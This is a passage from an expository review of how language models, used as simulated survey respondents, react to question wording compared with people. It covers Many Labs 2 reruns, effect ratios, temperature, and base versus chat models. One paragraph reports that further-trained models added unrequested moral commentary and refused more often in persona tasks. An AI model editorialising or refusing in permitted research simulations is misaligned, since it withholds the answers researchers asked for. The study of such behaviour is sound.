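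Survey researchers often begin a sensitive questionnaire by promising that nobody will judge the answers, because this reduces people's urge to conform. When Chapala and colleagues added such a promise, GPT-4.1-mini moved further from the human lean, by 0.065 on average, mostly by choosing the approved answers more often. If people would have reacted as survey researchers expect, the promise affected the model in the opposite way. An instruction to value logic and objectivity also moved GPT-4.1-mini further from the human lean.

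All these comparisons use people's answers to the original questions. According to the paper, nobody has asked people the reworded questions, so a closer match doesn't show that the model reacts to the new wording as people would. Suppose 50% of people choose the approved answer to the original question, and a simulated group does so 70% of the time. After rewording, the simulated figure falls to 52%, which looks like a success because it is close to the original 50%. But if only 40% of people would choose that answer to the reworded question, the simulation's error has fallen only from 20 points to 12. The rewording also shifted the simulated answers by 18 points, when it would shift people's by 10.

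This is plausible, since Chapala and colleagues chose neutral and indirect wording partly because earlier research had found that it makes people's answers less socially desirable too. A faithful simulated group would shift in the same way, so its answers would match human answers to the reworded question and move away from the human answers to the original question, which served as the target.

The third-person change has no exact human equivalent, since a pollster can't sensibly ask a respondent how "this respondent" would answer. It is better understood as a way of prompting the model. A researcher could choose that format using questions with known human answers, then apply it to both versions of a new wording test. The shared format wouldn't create a difference between the versions by itself, but it could change how much the tested wording affects the model's answers.

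Changing the evaluative words or the answer labels is riskier, because these are the features a wording test is meant to study. A researcher who found too little simulated support for spending on "welfare" could replace the word with "assistance to the poor" and might well get closer to the human figure for welfare. But real people's support differs by 45 points between the two wordings, so a simulated figure that matched human support for welfare would be far off for assistance to the poor, which is what the simulated group was asked about.

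## Language-model answers to the Many Labs 2 experiments

Many published effects in psychology shrink or disappear when other researchers repeat the experiment, so a model that fails to show one may be closer to real people than the published result is. *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 classic and recent findings. The team registered its plans in advance, and other researchers reviewed the protocols before data collection began. Each experiment ran in about half of 125 samples, which together contained 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated, with a statistically significant result in the original direction.

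Samples of this size give a quite precise estimate of the human effect. In one experiment, 49% of 3,609 people would travel to another shop to save money on a cheap item, while 32% of 3,619 would do so to save the same amount on an expensive item. The gap is 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 19. The original study, with 181 people, had found a gap of 39 points, so a model that reproduced the published figure would show an effect more than twice the real one.

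Klein and colleagues also found that the size of an effect depended more on which effect was being studied than on who took part. Results differed little between laboratory and online samples, or between rich Western countries and others. This makes the project a useful benchmark for models that answer without a persona, and so represent no particular population, because if an effect is about the same everywhere, a poor choice of population can't explain a large mismatch between the model's answers and the human results.

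### GPT-3.5 as the participant

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 of the 28 Many Labs 2 experiments on text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They left out the other 14 because they used pictures, handwriting, comparisons between countries or other features that didn't suit a text prompt. The model answered as itself. They ran each experiment about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, usually 520 times for each version.

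Only eight experiments produced data that the researchers could analyse as planned. Three of the eight results (37.5%) matched Many Labs 2 and three matched the original studies, with two results matching both. In one of those two, respondents expected others to handle a traffic ticket as they would themselves. In the other, they rated a scarf that was expensive for a scarf as a more generous gift than a coat that was cheap for a coat, even though the coat cost more. The third match with Many Labs 2 was a null result, in which reading about order in nature didn't affect people's or the model's willingness to pursue a goal.

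Another of the eight experiments changed only the label for people in a water shortage, calling them either "consumers" or "individuals", and asked how far the respondent trusted the others to use less water. Human respondents trusted "consumers" slightly less, with averages of 3.92 and 4.10 on a seven-point scale and a Cohen's $d$ of 0.12. In the paper's supplement, GPT-3.5's average is slightly higher for "consumers" (3.40) than for "individuals" (3.34), and the difference isn't significant. The main table gives 0.11 for GPT-3.5, which is close to the human effect size even though the difference is in the opposite direction.

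The custody experiment resembles the test of "forbid" and "not allow". Some respondents chose which of two parents should be awarded custody, and others chose which should be denied it. One parent had very good and very bad traits, and the other was average. If the verb makes no difference, the shares of respondents choosing the extreme parent under the two wordings should add up to 100%. They added up to 93% among people and 195.8% for GPT-3.5. The model nearly always chose the extreme parent when asked who should be awarded custody, and always did when asked who should be denied it.

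That is a wording effect of 96 points in favour of the extreme parent, compared with 7 points against that parent among people, so the effect ratio is about −14. Park and colleagues count the result as a successful replication of the original study, in which the shares added up to 119%. A model that always chose the same place in the list would also produce a total close to 200% if the extreme parent was always in that place. The researchers' follow-up tests with reversed options didn't include this question.

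### The "correct answer" effect

In the remaining six experiments, at least 99% of runs produced the same answer to a central question. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste or morals as if they had one right answer. In the shopping problem, the answer in every run of both versions was to make the trip. Every run also produced the answer that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others is wrong, although 17% of people in Many Labs 2 found this permissible. The model's self-reported politics were strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, while the human sample was 38% liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

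When the uniform reply is the outcome of the experiment, as in the shopping problem, the effect is zero percentage points. When researchers need the reply to sort respondents into groups, as with political views, they can't calculate an effect, because there are no liberals to compare with the conservatives. The trolley result is informative even though the planned test failed. The model found it permissible to divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five in 36% of runs, and it never found pushing the man permissible. That 36-point gap is two-thirds of the human gap of 54 points.

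Park and colleagues tested whether the answers were uniform because the prompts lacked personas. They repeated the question about pushing the man, adding random combinations of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education to the prompt. All 982 replies still judged pushing him wrong. This shows that demographic details don't always produce disagreement, though the test covered only one question on one model and the descriptions didn't mention politics.

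### Praise that depends on the order of the options

In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's side-effect experiment, a company chairman makes a decision with a side effect that is harmful in one version of the story and helpful in the other. People readily blame him for the harm but give him little praise for the help. This gap isn't a wording effect, because the two stories describe different events. Reversing the answer scale, however, changes the question rather than the story, and should have little influence on the replies.

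When the scale ran from "no praise" to "a lot of praise", 99.2% of runs chose "a lot". When Park and colleagues reversed it, 96.3% chose "no praise", so the model almost always picked the last option. Its answers about blame hardly changed. "A lot of blame" was chosen in 100% of runs in the first order and 93.7% in the second. The table gives average ratings from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot), with the model's averages calculated from the published counts.

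| Respondents | Blame for harm | Praise for help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Many Labs 2 | 6.03 | 2.54 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5, "a lot" listed last | 7.00 | 6.96 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, "a lot" listed first | 6.63 | 1.22 | 5.41 |
| GPT-3.5, average of both orders | 6.81 | 4.09 | 2.72 |

A researcher who used only the first order would conclude that GPT-3.5 lacks the human asymmetry between praise and blame, and one who used only the second would conclude that its asymmetry is about one and a half times as large as in humans. The average of the two orders is reasonably close to the human result, but almost none of the runs gave a moderate rating.

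The 99.2% figure comes from 520 runs, so its sampling error is less than half a percentage point. That error measures only how much the result would vary if the researchers sent the same prompt again, not whether the reply depends on the story or on the layout. The blame and praise replies were both nearly unanimous, and only the reversal showed that the praise replies depended on the layout.

Across the six experiments, Park and colleagues reversed the answer options for nine questions that had drawn near-unanimous replies. For six of these questions, at least 90% of runs still gave the original answer. The question about political self-description was one of the other three. After the reversal, 99.3% of runs chose strongly liberal, which had become the last option.

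### Why an effect disappears or becomes total

The way a model turns scores into probabilities helps to explain these extremes. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and its internal score for the first is higher than its score for the second by $g$. At temperature $T$, the probability of the first option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

A new wording that lowers $g$ by 1 can appear to have an effect of 1, 24 or 99 percentage points, depending on the starting value of $g$ and the temperature. At a temperature of 1, lowering $g$ from 5 to 4 reduces the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, and a researcher who samples a few hundred answers will probably miss the effect. Lowering $g$ from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces the probability from 62% to 38% at a temperature of 1, and from 99.3% to 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1.

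A human group's answers change more gradually than those of a model without personas, because only some people are close to switching, while the model starts every run from the same point. In the shopping problem, the price of the discounted item might have affected GPT-3.5 without ever bringing it close to choosing the stay-at-home answer. Reading the answer probabilities directly, instead of sampling replies, could detect such an effect.

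In one experiment, respondents chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. One version offered the prize for certain, and the other offered a 1% chance of winning it. Among people, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. With the kiss listed first, GPT-3.5 chose it every time in both versions. With the cash listed first, it chose the kiss in 100% of runs when it was certain but in 54% when it was unlikely. The effect of certainty on GPT-3.5's choices was therefore zero with one order and 46 points with the other.

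Low variance also inflates Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the answers. GPT-3.5 rated the scarf 1.98 points more generous than the coat, about twice the human difference of 0.89. But its ratings varied so little that $d$ was 9.25, compared with 0.78 for people, so the exaggeration looks twelvefold. Dividing by the human spread, as Bang and colleagues did in their framing test, avoids this problem.

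### Which satisfaction question comes first

One of the eight analysable experiments tested question order. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and two co-authors asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers were more strongly correlated when the relationship question came first, presumably because people still had their relationship in mind when they judged their life. Many Labs 2 found a small difference in the opposite direction.

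| Respondents | Correlation, relationship first | Correlation, life first | Difference ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1991 | 0.67 | 0.32 | +0.48 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.490 | −0.446 | −0.06 |

The last column is Cohen's $q$, the difference between two correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale near 1 and −1. Park and colleagues report +0.06 for GPT-3.5, but subtracting the correlations in the order used for the human data gives −0.06. The model's order effect is therefore in the same direction as the human one and almost the same size, but too small to distinguish from zero.

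But both of the model's correlations have the wrong sign. People who are happier with their relationship tend to be happier with their life, whereas runs that rated one higher tended to rate the other lower. If a researcher compared only the order effects, GPT-3.5 would seem to match the human results, even though each of its correlations differs from the human one by nearly 0.9.

Park and colleagues don't explain the negative correlations. Among people, a positive correlation can arise because some are generally more contented than others, but repeated runs of one prompt don't include such differences. Using different personas might introduce them, so this result is weak evidence about how a simulated group would answer.

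### Newer models

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave the same 14 experiments to GPT-4o and three small open models, again without personas. They collected 1,000 responses for each set-up and varied the temperature. The table shows results at a temperature of 1.

| Effect (measure) | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
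|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf more generous than coat ($d$) | 0.78 | −8.69 | −0.45 | −1.16 | 0.10 |
| Harmful side effect more intentional ($d$) | 1.75 | 10.39 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 3.04 |
| More willing to travel for cheap item (odds ratio; 1 is no effect) | 2.06 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| Question order ($q$) | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.18 | no result |

A negative sign in Saynova and colleagues' results appears to mark an effect opposite to the original finding. They don't define it, but their accuracy figures are correct only if it has that meaning. On that reading, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had very large effects in opposite directions for the scarf and the coat. Qwen's results were close to people's on the side effect and the shopping problem, but it also rated the coat as more generous.

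Lower temperatures made many effects larger or impossible to calculate. In the experiment using the words "consumers" and "individuals", GPT-4o's effect size ($d$) was 6.53 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.59 at 0.5, compared with 0.12 among people. Raising the temperature only partly helps, because at 1.5 Qwen and Mistral gave usable answers to just five experiments.

Saynova and colleagues tried to predict which findings would hold up with people, and they report an accuracy score (F1) of up to 0.77. Nine of the 14 findings held up, so predicting success every time would score slightly higher, at 0.78. When they couldn't calculate an effect from a model's replies, they counted that as a prediction of failure, so a model could be right about a failed finding just by giving the same reply every time.

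Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, which included personas, in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They used their HumanStudy-Bench platform to run 12 published studies on ten models, mostly smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test includes Knobe's experiment but isn't a rerun of Many Labs 2. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. When options were worded as gains or losses, the models often chose the sure option under both wordings.

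Telling a model to answer as a human participant didn't reliably help. Adding demographic details to that instruction raised the average agreement score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the uncertainty interval across studies included zero. Life stories made almost no difference on average, because they improved agreement on some effects and reduced it on others. The best combination of model and description scored 0.59, while Liu and colleagues estimate that repeating the studies with people would score about 0.85.

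They also drew each simulated participant at random from the ten models. This mixture scored 0.52, and only one of the ten models did better alone. Mixing models is an easy way to avoid unanimous replies, but the resulting disagreement reflects differences between the models, which may not match differences between people.

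## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

The table compares one result from each of the five sets of experiments. People and models answered the same questions only in the news-frame and custody-decision experiments. For the others, the human figure comes from similar experiments with different questions, so it is only a rough guide to how the models should have reacted.

| Change | Human effect | Simulated effect | Personas | Placebo change | Models |
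|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | 1 to 21 points, depending on the topic | −60 to +25 points | None | Typing errors | Nine base and chat models from 2023 |
| Agreeing with a statement instead of choosing between two | About 10 points | −12 to +19 points | None | Typing errors | The same nine |
| Losses instead of gains | 20 to 30 points | 27 to 79 points | None | Paraphrases | Six chat models from 2024 and 2025 |
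| News frame before a spending question | 0.10 standard deviations | 0.31 to 0.64 standard deviations | Yes | None reported | Two chat models from 2026 |
| "Award" custody instead of "deny" it | −7 points | +96 points | None | None for this question | One GPT-3.5 model |

Tjuatja and colleagues tested "forbid" and the agree-disagree statements, Chandramouli and Gernand tested the gains and losses, Bang and colleagues tested the news frames, and Park and colleagues tested the custody question. The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause, so comparisons within a single experiment are a better guide. For example, the only experiment with personas also used the newest models and added a news passage to the prompt, and any of these differences might explain why its effects were so exaggerated.

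### Matching opinions without matching reactions

Tjuatja and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers to the original Pew questions matched those of Pew's respondents, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set of results into the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had almost the same score, but they reacted differently to most wording changes. Turbo's forbid/allow score was +25 and Instruct's was +9. Removing the middle option raised moderate answers by 25 points for Turbo and 2 for Instruct. Adding "don't know" moved Turbo's answers 12 points in the wrong direction and barely affected Instruct's. The two models reacted similarly only when the question asked them to agree.

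So a model with roughly the right opinions won't necessarily react to new wording as people do. The two may still tend to go together. The largest Llama 2 base model had the best opinion score of the nine and also, by the researchers' count, the most human-like reactions (despite a score of −42 on "forbid"). But base models tend to spread their answers fairly evenly over the options, and an even spread is never very far from the opinions of a divided public.

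Three papers from 2026 question how much a match with poll results shows. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave groups of 500 personas questions with several permitted answers, such as which of 13 life events they had experienced, and also asked the same models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. Across nine comparisons, the direct estimates missed the published figures by 6.3 points on average and the simulated groups missed by 12.4. If a model can match a poll this well without simulating anyone, a match doesn't show that it has simulated the respondents.

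Direct estimation did less well when the answer wasn't public. For three demographic groups without published results, Doudkin found that repeating the national figures gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for direct estimates and 7.7 for the better of two ways of using personas. Doudkin declares a commercial interest in simulated panels, though his results count against the usual way of validating them.

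In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers. They simulated people answering 100 questions from each of two American surveys, then looked for the simulated respondent most similar to each real one. Their score focuses on the real people with the poorest matches. A score of about 1 means the simulated group covers the population as well as another human sample would, and a higher score means worse coverage.

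| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Random draws that also preserve correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The first random baseline matches the overall result for every question, apart from sampling noise, but each respondent's answers are unrelated to one another. It still covered real people better than any of the six language models did. Both baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. With more reasoning effort, a larger model size or a longer record of earlier answers, some models matched or beat the first baseline, but none matched the second.

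Both baselines are pure frequency matching, so they cannot respond to a new version of a question. Poor coverage could also matter more directly, because a simulated group of typical profiles might leave out people with unusual combinations of views, such as wanting both lower taxes and more public services. These people may be the ones with conflicting considerations. This is a conjecture, since neither Doudkin nor Kumagae and Kaneko compared how people and simulated groups react to a new wording.

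Even the opinion match can depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models answer policy questions as respondents to a large American election survey. Giving the models the same facts about a respondent in a different order could change the overall results by ten points or more. If a researcher uses the same order for both versions of a question, the order can't create a wording effect by itself, but it might still change the size of the effect. Shuffling the facts, as Kumagae and Kaneko did, would show whether it does.

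### Reversed, missing and exaggerated effects

A forecast that the new wording will change nothing is a useful baseline for the simulated effects. Its error is the size of the human effect, $|D_H|$. With an effect ratio of $R$, the simulation's error is

$$|D_M - D_H| = |R - 1|\,|D_H|,$$

which is smaller than $|D_H|$ only if $R$ is between 0 and 2. A simulation that more than doubles the human effect is therefore further off than one that doesn't react at all.

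Many of the results are poor by that standard. If the human effect in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios is 26 points, four of their six models did worse than a forecast of no effect. Both models in Bang and colleagues' framing test also did worse, with either kind of persona. The simulated effects in Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' 70 experiments were about twice the real size, so before correction they would do about as well as a forecast of no effect. But they ranked the treatments well, which a forecast of no effect can't do.

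Exaggerated effects are the best-supported pattern in these experiments, and they come mainly from chat models. They appear with and without personas, in models from several companies, and in both equivalence and issue frames. But chat models don't always show them. GPT-3.5's answers to the shopping problem didn't change at all, and the two smaller Llama 2 chat models had forbid/allow scores near zero.

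Reversals are less common and harder to attribute to the wording. The largest negative scores on "forbid" came from base models, but a preference for the letter "a" could have produced them. GPT-3.5's reversal on the custody question could also have come from a fixed preference for one position in the list. GPT-4o's reversal in the scarf and coat experiment has no such obvious explanation.

In Ge and colleagues' gambles, reasoning models mostly chose the higher average payoff whether the amounts were gains or losses. This is the clearest case of invariance in these models, but the gain and loss versions differed in their outcomes as well as their wording. When Zhang and colleagues described the same outcomes in two ways, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of their recommendations.

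Invariance and overreaction can have the same cause, because a model that gives almost the same answer on every run tends to switch completely or not at all when the wording changes. This also makes averages over many questions misleading. Suppose a change of wording shifts people's answers by 10 points on each of ten questions, while a model's answers don't change on nine of them and shift by 100 points on the tenth. The model's average effect is also 10 points, an effect ratio of 1, so it would look like a perfect match in a study that reports only the average. But its average error per question is 18 points, compared with 10 for a forecast of no effect.

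### Base, chat and reasoning models

The best way to isolate the effect of further training is to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Among the Llama 2 pairs, the base models reacted more strongly to "forbid" and the chat models more strongly to typing errors, but the letter preference makes the "forbid" difference hard to interpret. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Emulate or Estimate?* by removing the answer options. Three base models and their further-trained versions replied in free text to 59 Pew questions about the economy, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories.

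They also asked each model to estimate directly how a group had answered. The table gives the average error over seven conditions, one for the whole population and six for groups such as Republicans or Protestants. An error of 25% means a quarter of the answers would have to change to match the human results.

| Model | Answering as people: base | Answering as people: further trained | Estimating shares: base | Estimating shares: further trained |
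|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The base models were better at answering as people, while further training usually improved the estimates. Raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't give the further-trained models enough variety. But the base models' error was barely below the 27.1% they would have had by answering at random, with an even spread over the four options. They did better on the Wasserstein distance because their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

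The differences between groups are more informative. Compared with those among people, they were about 70% as large in the base models and about twice as large in the further-trained models. The base models also came closer to matching people on which groups differ most.

If simulated people react to a new wording much as they react to a change in the persona, effect ratios should be about 0.7 for base models and about 2 for chat models. The chat-model ratio fits the exaggerated effects in the other experiments. The base-model ratio would make sense if 30% of a base model's answers had nothing to do with the prompt, since that would shrink both group differences and wording effects. Grief-Albert and colleagues didn't reword any questions, so neither prediction has been tested.

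They suggest that a chat model plays a helpful assistant who plays the survey respondent, and that this narrows the range of answers. A simpler possibility is that further training makes outputs less random. Lower randomness alone could also exaggerate differences between groups, because it would turn a modest preference for one answer into a near-unanimous one.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their further-trained versions on a different task. Each prompt described someone who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a Republican who disliked Democrats, and the model had to give that person's opinion. With the same prompt, about 1% of the base models' replies and about 40% of the further-trained models' replies contained moral commentary. Adding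 an instruction not to editorialise reduced the commentary but increased outright refusals. Even with that instruction, the further-trained models matched the person's stated attitude about 20 percentage points less often than the base models.

The difference was largest for negative attitudes. On neutral attitudes, the further-trained models were slightly more consistent with the persona. In a second study, the models listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Further training brought the number of references to social groups closer to the human level, but moved the share of extreme descriptions further from it. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every simulation.

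Refusals alone could create a wording effect. Suppose 50 of 100 personas would say yes to either version of a question, but one version makes the model refuse to answer for 20 of the 50 who would say no. If the researcher drops the refusals, measured support on that version rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), although no persona has changed its view. A harsh word such as "forbid" or "suicide" might well have this effect in a chat model. Researchers should report refusals separately for each wording.

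Much less is known about reasoning models. None of the experiments in the table compared a reasoning model with a chat model on simulated people. In Kumagae and Kaneko's study, reasoning effort made some models' simulated respondents more like real ones, but the study did not vary the question wording. Asking chat models to explain their answers made little difference in Tjuatja and colleagues' experiments, though this is a weak substitute for testing a model trained to reason.

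### Who changes their answer

An average wording effect doesn't show which people changed their answers. A trait that makes the effect larger or smaller is called a moderator. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) analyzed 27 experiments in national surveys and found little support for the assumption that attitude strength is a moderator, with firm opinions less affected by changes in wording.

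It remained unclear whether attitude strength affects how susceptible people are to wording and context effects. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, argued that it does, having measured attitude strength in several ways three weeks before testing the effect of earlier questions. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, studied the problem again with other measures, including how quickly people answer and how extreme their views are.

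Part of the disagreement may come from treating attitude strength as a single property. In the question-order study that Zaller and Feldman cite, the people who shifted had mixed feelings about an issue that was very important to them. A researcher who measured only importance would have classed their attitudes as strong and expected their answers to stay the same.

Education may also influence how strongly wording affects people, because those who find a question difficult may settle for the first acceptable answer. Sowmya Narayan and Jon Krosnick reported in 1996 that education changes the size of some response effects but not others. Education seems to matter little for risky choices, where Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal of preferences in physicians and university faculty as in students. An accurate simulation would therefore show differences by education for some wording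 changes and almost none for others.

Tjuatja and colleagues checked whether models shift more on questions where they are less certain. They measured uncertainty with normalised entropy,

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a model's 50 answers that went to option $i$, and $n$ is the number of options. $H$ is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. They found no consistent link between uncertainty and the size of the shift, and took this as another difference from people.

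Their full results differ between models, however. In four models (the two GPT-3.5 models, Solar and the largest Llama 2 chat model), greater uncertainty went with larger shifts for all five kinds of change except removing the middle option. In the other five models, the correlation was positive in only 3 of 25 cases.

Some of that positive correlation could be noise. Two sets of 50 answers from an evenly divided model differ by about 8 percentage points on average even when the question stays the same, while two sets from a model that gives one answer 98% of the time differ by about 2. Uncertain answers will therefore seem to shift more. The test also assumes that confident people are harder to shift, an assumption Krosnick and Schuman questioned.

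A more basic problem is that the test compares questions, while the human research compares people answering the same question. Suppose half of a group firmly says yes and half firmly says no. The group's entropy is 1, but nobody is undecided, and a new wording may have no effect. If everyone is undecided, the entropy is also 1, but the wording effect could be large. A model without personas can't distinguish these groups. With personas, a researcher could calculate the entropy of each simulated person's repeated answers and check whether the undecided people shift most when the wording changes.

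Matching the moderators is a harder test than matching the average because many patterns of individual shifts produce the same average. Suppose 30% of a population is torn on an issue and shifts by 20 points when the wording changes, while the rest don't shift. The average effect is 6 points, and a model in which every persona shifts by 6 points matches it. In another population where 60% of people are torn, the human effect is 12 points, but the model still gives 6. Checking only the average in the first population would not reveal that the model fails in the second.

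Current models may well get the moderators wrong. Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on a persona's party and much less on its other traits, so education may have too little influence on who shifts. When a model does use a trait, it may exaggerate the differences between groups, as the further-trained models did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison. Personas also usually omit attitude strength.

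Testing whether wording effects differ between groups also requires a large human sample. With 500 people per wording and evenly split opinion, the standard error of the average effect is about 3.2 points. If the researcher divides the sample into equal halves by education, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 6.3 points. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many respondents.
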